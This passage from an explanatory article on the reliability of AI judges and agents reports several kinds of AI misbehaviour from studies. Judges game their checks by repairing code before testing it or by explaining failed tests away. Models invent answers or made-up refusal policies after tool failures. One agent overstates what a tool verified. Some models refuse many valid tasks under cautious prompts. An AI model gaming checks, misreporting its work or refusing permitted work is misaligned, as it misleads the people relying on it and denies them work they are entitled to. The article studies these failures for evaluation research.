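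The team's newer judge runs the page in a browser. A planning model writes a complete list of actions, such as clicks and form entries, from the task and a description of the page. Playwright, a program that controls browsers, carries out the list and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages. Another model then scores sampled frames from the recording together with the source code. The team chose a fixed list because a judge that decides on each action after seeing the previous result costs more, and its mistakes can build up.

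A fixed list of actions can make a working page look broken in the recording, because if the first click opens a notice that covers the page, the later clicks may do nothing. The team's results suggest that poorly chosen actions lower a page's rating. When the planner also received the grading checklist, the average Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons, rose by about 15 points for both models whose pages the team tested. The standard deviation between repeated runs was 5 to 11 points.

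The team also repeated different stages to find which causes the most variation, but five repeats per stage are probably too few. For one Qwen model, repeating the entire process gave a standard deviation of 2.8 points, while repeating only the judging gave 11.4. The entire process includes judging, so it should vary at least as much.

The newer judge worked better than the older ones as a source of training scores, and the length of the agents' code stayed stable. In a separate test, the team trained a Qwen model on pages that this judge had selected, and the model's score from human graders rose from 78 to 84.

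### Role confusion in a judge of whole codebases

Another Qwen judge grades entire codebases that an agent has written from a specification. It turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the code and gives an overall score. The team tested it on 104 projects, each with up to four attempts by different models, and compared its scores with the results of each project's original tests. One measure is how often the attempt the judge scored highest also did best on the tests. Choosing at random among four attempts would succeed about a quarter of the time.

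The team changed the judge's instructions in five steps. The table also gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

| Version | Problem it was meant to fix | Best attempt chosen | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | The judge read the code but ran no tests, or only a few simple ones | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| v2 | It tested single functions but never the whole program | 63.9% | 0.420 |
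| v3 | Role confusion | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| v4 | It read too much of the code | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| v5 | The rules seemed too general | 59.6% | 0.471 |

The problem behind v2 is almost the reverse of the pandas example. Some codebases could not start because of import errors or conflicting packages, yet the judge gave them good scores because their individual functions worked. Here the import error was a real fault, and the judge never ran the command that would have shown it.

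The Qwen Team uses "role confusion" to mean that the judge stopped acting as a judge. It did this in three ways, all of which raise the score of faulty code. Sometimes it repaired the code before testing it, so a successful run showed only that the repaired version worked. Sometimes it ran the tests already in the codebase instead of writing its own, although the agent's tests may contain the agent's mistakes. Sometimes, when a test failed, it argued that the program's different behaviour was acceptable.

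The last of these is hard to forbid outright, because a failed test is sometimes wrong, as with the misspelt message. A judge should be able to dismiss a failure, but only after comparing the expected result with the specification. A developer can prevent the other two more simply, by giving the judge a read-only copy of the code and hiding the agent's tests.

The evidence that the new instructions fixed role confusion is weak. From v2 to v3, Kendall's τ rose slightly, but the judge chose the best attempt slightly less often. The other gains are uncertain too, because the team developed the instructions on the same 104 projects it used to measure them, and some runs produced no readable report. In a later comparison, v4 with what appears to be the same model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, chose the best attempt 62.6% of the time, compared with 67.4% earlier.

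Most measures got worse at v5, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain. That version added long lists of forbidden commands and more procedural rules, and the team concludes that the judge could not follow so many rules at once.

Stronger models helped somewhat. With v4, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the best attempt 70.4% of the time. The instructions define a score of at least 8 out of 10 as good enough to pass, but the codebases that Opus scored that high passed on average only 61.5% of the original tests. Some of those tests may require details that the specification leaves out, but the judge probably also missed many real faults.

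### Blaming the assistant by default

The Qwen Team also uses a judge to label conversations between a coding assistant and software engineers. This judge doesn't run code. It marks each user message as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous work. If a user pastes an error they got while following the assistant's instructions, the judge must mark the message as negative unless there is clear evidence that something else caused the error.

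One of the team's labelled examples closely resembles the pandas trace. The user's message is `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'tkinter'`, and the team labelled this an execution error by the assistant. Tkinter is Python's standard toolkit for windows and buttons, but some Linux systems install it separately, so the code may have been correct. Arguably, the assistant should also have checked what was installed. The label doesn't distinguish these two cases.

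The judge records separately whether the user's complaint was fair. For example, if a user is annoyed that the assistant can't read a file that another process has locked, the message is negative but the complaint is unfair. The judge marked the complaint as unfair in about 0.8% of negative messages. The true share may be higher, because the judge gets only a summary of the tool calls and would often be unable to tell that the environment was at fault.

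A default like this may be reasonable for a judge that labels what users feel, but it would make a judge of code correctness falsely reject code whenever the environment fails without explanation.

### Finding the error in a long trace

So far, the judge has been shown the relevant error, but in the record of a long agent run it must first find the error among dozens of steps. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this, built from 148 agent runs on web research or software repair. Each run is a series of spans, which are single units of activity such as a model call or a tool call. Annotators marked 841 errors, including misread tool results, timeouts, missing permissions and repeated calls.

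In one software run, the agent misread a result. It tried to print the first 20 files of a project, but its variable held a single string, so the program printed the string's first 20 characters, one per line (D, i, r, e, c, t, o, r, y and so on). The agent remarked that the variable did not seem to contain file paths and investigated no further. To find this error, a judge has to notice that the letters spell "Directory structure".

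The judge in *TRAIL* receives the whole trace at once and must list each error with its span and category. The best of the original models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18.3% of errors in web research traces and 5.0% in software repair traces. Length is part of the problem, since the software traces average about 617,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and three of the eight models could not process them. Accuracy at locating errors also fell as traces got longer (rank correlation −0.51).

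In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. They also built a system that judges each span separately and adds a few checks on the whole run. The table gives the share of reported errors with the right span, and the share with both the right span and the right category.

| Judge | Web research: span | Web research: both | Software: span | Software: both |
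|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 25.9% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The newer models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when they read the whole trace, even though Madvil and colleagues left out the traces that were too long for those models (6% to 9% of the web traces and 23% to 29% of the software traces). With GPT-5.4, dividing the trace into spans made far more difference than using a newer model.

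But these percentages measure only whether the reported errors are real, so a judge can score well while missing many others. Deshpande and colleagues counted 575 spans with an error out of 1,987, so a judge that flagged every span would get about 29% of its locations right. GPT-5.4's 29.2% on web research may therefore be no better than flagging everything. A separate F1 score for error categories also accounts for missed errors. Judging span by span improved that score less, from 0.43 to 0.55 on web research and from 0.50 to 0.70 on software. Madvil and colleagues were also testing their own system, and another model translated its findings into the benchmark's categories.

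The labels are also inconsistent in places. In one run, an agent repeatedly called a tool for scrolling a page with malformed arguments. The annotators blamed the tool call in two steps and the model that wrote the arguments in the next two, although the mistake was the same. A judge that consistently named the model would lose points on two of the four steps.

Other studies also find that judges get near the error more often than they locate it exactly. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o came within two steps of the labelled error on 18% of the *TRAIL* runs but never named the exact step. Guessing the middle step every time gave the correct answer on 10% of the web runs and 3% of the software runs.

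*TrajAudit* (2026), a system that diagnoses failed coding runs, found the decisive error 54% to 57% of the time when it was near the middle of a run, but only 19% to 26% of the time when it was in the first fifth. An early mistake in a plan may have no visible effect until much later, and the system then tends to blame the step where the effect appears. The judge in the pandas case made the same mistake on a smaller scale when it blamed the place where the run stopped.

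Tracking errors through the run helps a little. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looks for evidence of each error and then works out what became of it. It found the critical step 34.1% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the same model with a direct prompt.

### When execution results help and when they hurt

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models compared short programs with their specifications, without any execution results, and often rejected correct programs. More elaborate prompts made this worse, although in several settings the models then accepted almost no faulty code. A judge with this tendency may be quick to treat a missing package as proof that the code is faulty.

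Execution results can correct this tendency or add to it. In the earlier tests by Findeis and colleagues, tools improved verdicts on competition programming but worsened verdicts on simple programs, probably because running the code introduced noise.

Studies of code repair suggest that models can use clear error messages. *PROBE* (2026) found that compiler feedback raised the success rate of code-writing models by about 5 percentage points on average, and that Rust's detailed messages were especially useful. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models received runtime errors and details of failed tests on 32 hard problems, and all four solved more problems. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily over repeated attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained less.

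Repair is more forgiving than judging, however, because a model that misreads a trace will usually see another failed run and can try again.

A correct verdict doesn't show that the judge understood the fault. *Solver to System* (2026) tested whether models could recognise broken programs for simulating physical systems. A human expert then checked the explanations in 20 cases where a model had correctly judged a program invalid. Four of the ten explanations by Gemini 2.5 Flash contained an incorrect claim. The same misunderstanding could lead to a wrong verdict on another program.

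### Making failed runs easier to interpret

A developer can give the judge a structured result instead of a raw log. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gives a model that is revising its own program a single line such as "Time Limit Exceeded at testcase 6 (Score: 25/100)". The line distinguishes wrong answers, exceeded time limits and compile errors, and is followed by the compiler's output only for compile errors. A judge given a similar line would not have to search through hundreds of messages for the decisive one.

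For the pandas example, a useful summary would be "0 tests run; stopped while importing; missing package: pandas". The test count matters most, because zero means the program's behaviour was never tested. It would also expose a run that returned exit code 0 without finding any tests. The judge should still be able to open the full log, since the summary may leave out details it needs.

A control run on known-good code helps to separate the program from everything around it:

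| Known-good code | Evaluated program | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The program, or a test that demands unstated details |
| Fails | Fails | The environment, the harness or the test |
| Fails | Passes | A test that expects the wrong result |
| Passes | Passes | Nothing yet, if the test also fails on known-bad code |

When the Qwen Team builds its training tasks, it requires each test script to fail on the project before the fix and pass after it, and an agent repairs any script that doesn't. This check would catch a missing package, because the script would fail on the fixed project too. It would miss the misspelt message if the fixed code prints the same misspelling, so the team also needs a judge to compare the tests with the description.

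A judge often has no known-good solution, but it can still run `python -c "import pandas"` on its own. If that fails, the package is missing regardless of what the agent wrote. The judge can also run one trivial test that must pass and one that must fail, to check that the harness reports both correctly.

Repeating a failed run helps rule out chance. If a good program fails a test by chance in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will fail three times in a row only about once in 8,000. But repetition can't reveal a missing package, because the run will fail the same way every time.

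Rerunning only the failures also makes a judge too lenient. Suppose a program has a real timing fault and fails half its runs. A judge that allows up to three attempts and accepts the first pass will accept this program 87.5% of the time. The judge should set the number of runs in advance and count all the results. If the results are mixed, running the known-good code the same number of times will help to show whether the program or the test is unreliable.

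## Believing a tool that is wrong

A judge can call a suitable tool, read the output correctly and still reach a wrong verdict because the output is false. Suppose a judge has to check the sentence "The museum is open on Mondays". A search returns the museum's hours from 2023, when it was open on Mondays, but it is now closed on that day. The judge therefore accepts a false sentence. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, calls this a silent error, meaning the result has a valid format but a wrong value, and no error message appears.

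A true result can also mislead the judge. The search may return the current hours of the museum's café, which does open on Mondays. The page is correct but answers a different question. The judge could catch the outdated hours by checking a second source, but it can avoid the café mistake just by comparing the page with the sentence.

### How much a tool result should count

Even an unreliable tool provides some evidence, so the judge has to decide how far to move its verdict. Suppose 20% of the work is flawed, and an automatic checker flags 90% of the flawed work and 15% of the sound work. Out of 100 items, it flags 18 of the 20 flawed ones and 12 of the 80 sound ones. The probability that a flagged item is flawed is therefore

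$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.12} = 0.6$$

A judge that treats the flag as final is wrong on 40% of flagged items, although the checker catches nine flaws in ten. The answer also depends heavily on how common flaws are:

| Share of work that is flawed | Flagged item is flawed | Unflagged item is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 60% | 2.9% |
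| 50% | 86% | 10.5% |

A flag is 0.9/0.15 = 6 times as likely for flawed work as for sound work. This is Wald's ratio, and it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 6, from 1:4 (20%) to 6:4 (60%). If the checker tests something unrelated to the flaw, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 20%.

If a calculator is wrong once in 10,000 calls and a model is wrong once in 20, the model should normally prefer the calculator's answer to its own. An experiment that makes every calculator result false shows how a model handles the rare bad call. It does not show that trusting the calculator is a bad policy. Trust is harder to defend when the result is absurd or comes from a web search.

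### Experiments with faulty tools

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, simple arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. The output had a wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. The models tended to copy it and invent a justification, and they were far less accurate than with no calculator. A warning that the tool can be wrong helped most of them. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%. Gemini 1.5 already scored 93% and gained only 2 points.

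Sun and colleagues also asked the models to accept or reject the calculator's output, which is closer to judging. Half of the 600 outputs were correct. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 92% right and Command-R, a smaller model, got 62%. Whether a model rejected a wrong output depended more on how many characters differed from the correct answer than on the numerical size of the error. This suggests the models were not making a rough estimate first, as a person might.

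In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models. The models answered factual questions using web search, summarised documents with the help of another model, and did arithmetic with a code executor. The researchers replaced the relevant part of each tool result with something false but plausible. For example, in one set of search results they replaced the current German chancellor with a former one.

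The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is the same share among items that the model gets right without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

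All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given the altered search results. The models adopted absurd results less often, but they still accepted 12.6% of unrelated search answers, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, and 24.5% of calculations that were wrong by a factor of two or more. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible false answers about half the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

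These rates don't show directly how many errors the models noticed. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured this in six models doing tasks such as booking travel or managing files, with one fault in each faulty run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. But they did the same in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked, so the wrong value raised the rate by only 32 percentage points.

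### Fact-checking with misleading evidence

The models in those experiments were mostly doing tasks, not grading them. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a small test of a judge, in which Claude Opus 4.8 received the same prompt with or without evidence. On 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, the model got 51 right with no evidence, 55 with the benchmark's reference evidence, and only 24 with passages found by a simple keyword method. The same method lowered accuracy less on 55 climate claims, from 69.1% to 60.0%.

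Over-trust may not explain every lost verdict. AVeriTeC includes "not enough evidence" as a verdict, so the model may sometimes have recognised that the passages were inadequate and lost a point for saying so. Either way, it scored lower with poor search results than with no search.

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their belief in false news claims from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 had fabricated supporting evidence for each claim and then revised it to remove conflicts with well-known facts. When the prompt included this evidence, which the models had no way to check, belief scores rose by 93.0% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average score rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Human experts found 89.5% of the evidence credible, so some increase in belief was reasonable, but a score near 4 is high for a claim supported only by unconfirmed evidence.

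*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested agents that could check what they read. The agents searched artificial webs, containing 15,476 articles in total, for answers about invented people and events. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search's results. In those runs, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and the accuracy of o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%.

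True claims had support from several articles, while the false ones typically appeared in only one. The agents had up to 100 rounds to search and read, but GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls with the false article and 6.5 without it. In a small comparison, people using the same search tool scored 93% with the false article and 98% without it. The agents were answering questions rather than grading answers, but a fact-checking judge has to compare sources the same way.

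### A true result that answers another question

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents hold back when they should, describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash was acting as an agent, not a judge. The model had to match peaks in a user's heart rate with GPS records and a symptom log. Two GPS entries placed the user about 7 km apart within 10 minutes, which is implausible for someone on foot.

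The agent called a tool named `verify_wellness_evidence`, which checks only whether the times in the records line up. They did, so the tool approved the evidence. Gemini 3 Flash then reported that the "timestamps have been verified and are in full alignment" and presented its findings with full confidence. The statement about the timestamps was true, but the tool had not checked the locations. It would have approved the evidence whether or not the locations were plausible, so its approval gave no information about them (a likelihood ratio of 1).

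None of the other models that Liu and colleagues examined on this task flagged the problem either. Some attributed the distance to the user being "likely in transit". That is possible, since 7 km in 10 minutes is an ordinary speed for a car, but these models didn't check it or express any doubt. The tool's name may have contributed to the error, because "verify evidence" suggests a much broader check than comparing times. A developer could name the tool `check_timestamps_match` instead and have it list what it did not check.

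Judges can make a similar mistake when a search finds nothing about a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), which uses a model to check encyclopedia articles written by other models, warns that a judge without special instructions treats evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it. Its prompt therefore allows "refuted" only when a statement in the evidence contradicts the claim. For example, if an article claims that a person married twice and a biography doesn't mention the second marriage, the verdict should be "insufficient".

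### Why models accept tool results

Yang and colleagues gave six models the same corrupted content either through a tool call or as information from the user. False code output reached the final answer in 40.2% of cases when it came from a tool, and in 1.8% when it came from the user. For search results, the rates were 75.4% and 77.4%, so the source made little difference. Neither comparison is exact, because the conditions also differed in whether the model could use the tool.

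The evidence about status labels is clearer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi (2026) gave models tool results that were always unusable. The models gave no dishonest answers when the status was "error", but up to 45.3% of responses were dishonest when the status was "ok" and the value was stale, missing or garbled. In the dishonest responses, the model either gave a value that the result could not support or invented a policy that prevented it from answering. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents notice error messages much more often than wrong values.

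Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents give too much weight to the top search result. This is conjecture, as they acknowledge, because they always put the false article first. They also wrote each false article specifically for its question, so its relevance, rather than its rank, may have persuaded the agents.

In the study by Wan and colleagues, more polished evidence was more persuasive. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's belief score was 1.72 with fabricated evidence from an earlier method, 3.57 after one round of the new method and 3.91 after three. But the revisions removed factual conflicts as well as improving the style, so the experiment shows that plausible evidence persuades models but doesn't isolate the effect of confident wording.

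Models may have learned to trust tools because the tools in their training were nearly always right. Shah and Ozgur propose something similar for search, but nobody in these studies compared models trained with different shares of false results. Yang and colleagues gave three models further training that rewarded correct answers after both true and false search results. The rate at which one model adopted false answers fell from 83.1% to 80.6%, and the rate rose slightly in the other two. If the habit comes from training, this modest amount of further training didn't remove it.

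Sometimes a model notices the problem but gives the tool too much weight and accepts the result anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where the models had accepted false code output. One model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of those cases and contained the correct value in 73%. For the other model, the figures were 96% and 64%.

### Testing the remedies

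#### A second source

If a second, independent checker with the same error rates also flags an item, the probability of a flaw rises from 0.6 to 0.9. It stays at 0.6 if both checkers rely on the same outdated page.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) combines a deterministic program with Claude Opus 5.5 to trace the numbers in AI-written research papers to the results they came from. On a held-out set, Claude alone accepted 102 claims, of which 91 were traceable. When both methods had to agree, they accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. Requiring agreement cut the number of untraceable claims accepted from 11 to 1, but also lost 40 traceable ones. The two methods are not fully independent, because Claude sees only the candidate results that the program retrieves.

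#### Stated reliability figures

A judge could use the calculation above if it knew the tool's error rates, but current models respond weakly to such figures. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels. The models adopted 71.5% of results labelled 0.10 and 73.7% of those labelled 0.95. Without labels or the instruction, they adopted 75.4%. The source label "Wikipedia" also lowered the rate, to 72.4%, so the instruction may account for much of the reduction.

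Sun and colleagues likewise found that confidence scores generally added little to a plain warning. Doing the calculation in software and giving the judge the resulting probability, such as 0.6, may work better than giving it a flag and two error rates.

#### Known cases

A developer can estimate a checker's error rates by running it on work with known verdicts. *SynthTools* (2025) did this for a model that judges tool responses, using some deliberately mismatched calls and responses, and the model was right in 680 of 698 cases. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a checker flags 15 of 100 sound items, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. In the example above, the probability that a flagged item is flawed would then be between about 0.5 and 0.7.

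A judge can also test a tool during a run by trying it on a problem with a known answer. In the arithmetic experiment by Yang and colleagues, the corrupted executor changed every number it printed, so running `print(2 + 2)` would have revealed the fault. This test helps less when a tool fails only on certain inputs, as a search engine does when one of its pages is outdated.

Automatic checks on tool results can catch some faults without relying on the judge. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a detector on faults based on real incidents. The detector caught 25 of the 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text. It flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, so it would rarely interrupt normal work.

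#### Instructions to check

General advice has mixed results. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but they still detected about 60% of wrong values, the same as before. Sun and colleagues' warning worked much better, perhaps because their models had only one output to examine and did not have to continue a longer task.

Requiring a model to state its assessment of a tool result seems to work better than giving it advice. Sethi made models state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before they answered, which reduced dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. A judge could likewise be required to state what a tool tested and whether that settles the question. This would suit the GPS case, though Sethi tested unusable results rather than true results that answer a different question.

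### The cost of too much scepticism

A judge that ignores its tools can do worse than one that trusts them completely. In the example with 100 items, a judge that passes everything gets 20 verdicts wrong, while one that treats every flag as final gets 14 wrong.

Prompts that encourage doubt can also make a judge reject correct results. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with what they already knew, the models adopted false answers less often (67.6% of the time, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if the models answered correctly every time they avoided a false answer, the prompt would improve overall accuracy only when more than about 30% of results were false. Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption of false answers less, to 70.0%, but did not change accuracy with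 correct results.

A sceptical prompt can make an agent doubt a tool's wrong results without much reducing its trust in correct ones. In *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, a tool falsely reported that an object in the picture was absent. A sceptical prompt raised the agent's belief that the object was there from 0.142 to 0.461, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the tool was right, the prompt barely changed the agent's belief, from 0.993 to 0.991.

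How much a model gains from being told to hold back when something is wrong seems to depend on how cautious it already is. Liu and colleagues gave three agents a strong instruction of this kind. Gemini 3 Flash correctly held back in 75.1% of the cases that called for it, up from 44.0%, but it also refused 11.5% of valid tasks, up from 5.4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 43.0% to 67.0%, and its refusals of valid tasks rose only from 7.6% to 9.5%. Claude Opus 4.7, the most cautious at the start, rose from 79.0% to 92.9%, but its refusals of valid tasks rose from 18.8% to 40.7%. Each task came in a valid and an invalid version, and the share of pairs handled correctly rose from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek, but fell from 59.1% to 51.2% for Claude.

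## Rejecting a tool result that is right

A judge can also keep a false belief after a tool has returned the correct answer. The belief often comes from training, and it may have been true when the model was trained.

Suppose a judge's training data ends in early 2025, when Anna Berg was mayor of a town. Jonas Lind replaced her in January 2026. In mid-2026, the judge grades the answer "The mayor is Jonas Lind". It searches and finds "Mayor Jonas Lind, in office since 1 January 2026" on the town's website, but still fails the answer.

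The log shows a suitable search, a correct result and a false reject, which could have come about in several ways:

- **The judge never used the result.** It writes "Anna Berg is the mayor" and would have written the same after an empty search.
- **It read the result and discounted it.** It writes that the website names Lind, but that Berg has been mayor since 2021, so the page is probably mistaken.
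- **It cited the result and decided otherwise.** It writes "According to the town's website, the mayor is Anna Berg", or it reports the page correctly and still enters "incorrect".

A developer can tell these apart by running the judge again with an invented name, Carla Voss, in place of Lind on the page. If the judge's reasoning doesn't change, the judge probably never used the result. If it now mentions Voss and dismisses her, it read the page and discounted it. The developer can catch a false citation without a second run by comparing the judge's citation with the page.

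When a prompt contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, researchers call it a context-memory conflict. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists this alongside conflicts between two texts in the prompt and conflicts within the model's memory. According to Sethi's summary, an early study, ClashEval (2024), showed that altered search results can override correct knowledge. Later findings are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, false search results often replaced answers that the models knew. Other models keep to what they remember even when the text they are given contradicts it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) conclude that whether a model follows the text or its memory depends on the task and on the form in which the information arrives.

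### Judges with a swapped reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts on purpose by replacing reference answers with false ones. Their 13 judges call no tools. Each judge receives a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, and has to grade by the reference.

Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (facts about people and things), and 452 from FreshQA, where some answers change over time. For a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the true answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaced him with another person from the same dataset, Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A plausible swap replaced him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps, and the researchers kept only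 those that all 13 judges considered false.

They then wrote one answer to match each reference and had the judges grade every combination of answer and reference. The judge only has to compare two names. If the reference is Lehmann, it should pass an answer that names Lehmann and fail one that names Buffon.

The table shows the results for random swaps. The last two columns cover NQ-Open with the swapped reference.

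| Judge | Fall in accuracy, NQ-Open (points) | Fall in accuracy, SciQ (points) | Matching answers failed | True but non-matching answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 73.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 45.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 49.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 49.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 25.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.8% | 29.3% |
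| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3% | 7.4% |

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, which is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' claim that all the judges lose substantial accuracy. Their claim that size alone doesn't help is better supported. On NQ-Open, the Qwen-2.5 judges with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters lost 23.7, 30.4 and 24.2 points.

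They also stress that judges reject answers that match the reference. GPT-4o did this for almost three answers in four. The thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, mostly made the opposite error and passed true answers they had memorized, even though the reference contradicted them. In the mayor example, this would mean passing "Anna Berg" after the website listed Lind as mayor. A judge that relies on its memory instead of the reference can therefore produce false accepts as well as false rejects.

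Plausible swaps reduced accuracy less. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.0 points on NQ-Open instead of 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell by only 3.5. The judges also did better on FreshQA with facts that change quickly than with facts that never change. A new mayor is a plausible answer to a question whose answer changes, so the largest drops in the table probably overstate the risk in that example.

Other comparisons support memory as the cause. Swapping in a famous person lowered accuracy more than swapping in an obscure one, perhaps because the judges had memorized more facts about the famous person that contradicted the reference. Lee and colleagues also took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference, so changing the reference does not by itself lower accuracy. The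 judges graded about equally well by the original reference even though it contradicted their own answers. They may have had low confidence in these facts and so been more likely to follow the reference.

### Whether instructions or reasoning repair the fault

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The standard prompt labels the reference the "gold target" but has no instruction for cases where it looks wrong. Adding an instruction to grade only by the reference, and not to override it with outside knowledge, reduced the fall from 37.3 to 22.5 points on NQ-Open and from 48.7 to 34.1 on SciQ. Unclear instructions may therefore explain 30% to 40% of the original fall, but GPT-4o still made many errors with explicit instructions. Worked examples with swapped references helped much less, and not at all on SciQ.

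Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the fall on all four datasets when the swaps were plausible, for example from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA. When the swaps were random, it increased the fall on three of the four, including from 48.7 to 66.2 points on SciQ. Taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts changed little.

In one failure, the question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer had been swapped to the actor Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then failed an answer that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had appealed to its own knowledge in the same way. Because they selected cases that went wrong, this explains the failures but doesn't show how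 common they are.

Training a model to reason seems to help more than asking it to reason. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 7.2 points on NQ-Open, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version. But the thinking version of the smaller Qwen-3-4B lost 40.0 points on SciQ, compared with 44.3 for the ordinary version. The versions also differ in training, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause of the smaller losses.

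### Judges that search the web

Unlike a reference answer, which the task defines as correct, a search result may be wrong, so a judge has to decide whether to believe it. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had four small judges grade short factual answers, first from memory and then with three search results. Search improved accuracy by 3 to 44 points in all 32 combinations of judge, dataset and answering model.

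These judges often gave up a false belief, even one they had stated confidently. Qwen3-14B first called it "a well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a certain character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, but changed its verdict after the search results named Johnny Depp.

Between 12% and 32% of the verdicts were still wrong after the search. Badshah and colleagues describe cases in which the judge reached the wrong verdict even though the results contained the evidence, for example because no result used the exact words of the answer. They also describe irrelevant results, insufficient results and disputed labels, but they don't count the cases of each kind, so their figures don't show how often a judge rejected a correct result.

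In their full system, the judge searches only if it is unsure of its first verdict. A judge that is sure about Anna Berg would not open the town's website. To limit such errors, Badshah and colleagues set the required level of confidence using examples with known verdicts. This works if new cases resemble the examples, but examples from before the election would not include a judge that was confidently wrong about the new mayor.

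### How often agents ignore what a tool returns

*ToolFailBench*, from July 2026, measures this in 19 models that answer questions. It has 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. When a task needs a tool, a simulated one returns a value that differs from what a model is likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price, and the model should report that value. The two Llama-3.1 models behaved very differently from the other 17, so the table lists them separately.

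| Failure | What the model did | 17 other models | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped tool | Made no valid call when it needed one | 11.8–28.5% | 24.2% | 20.6% |
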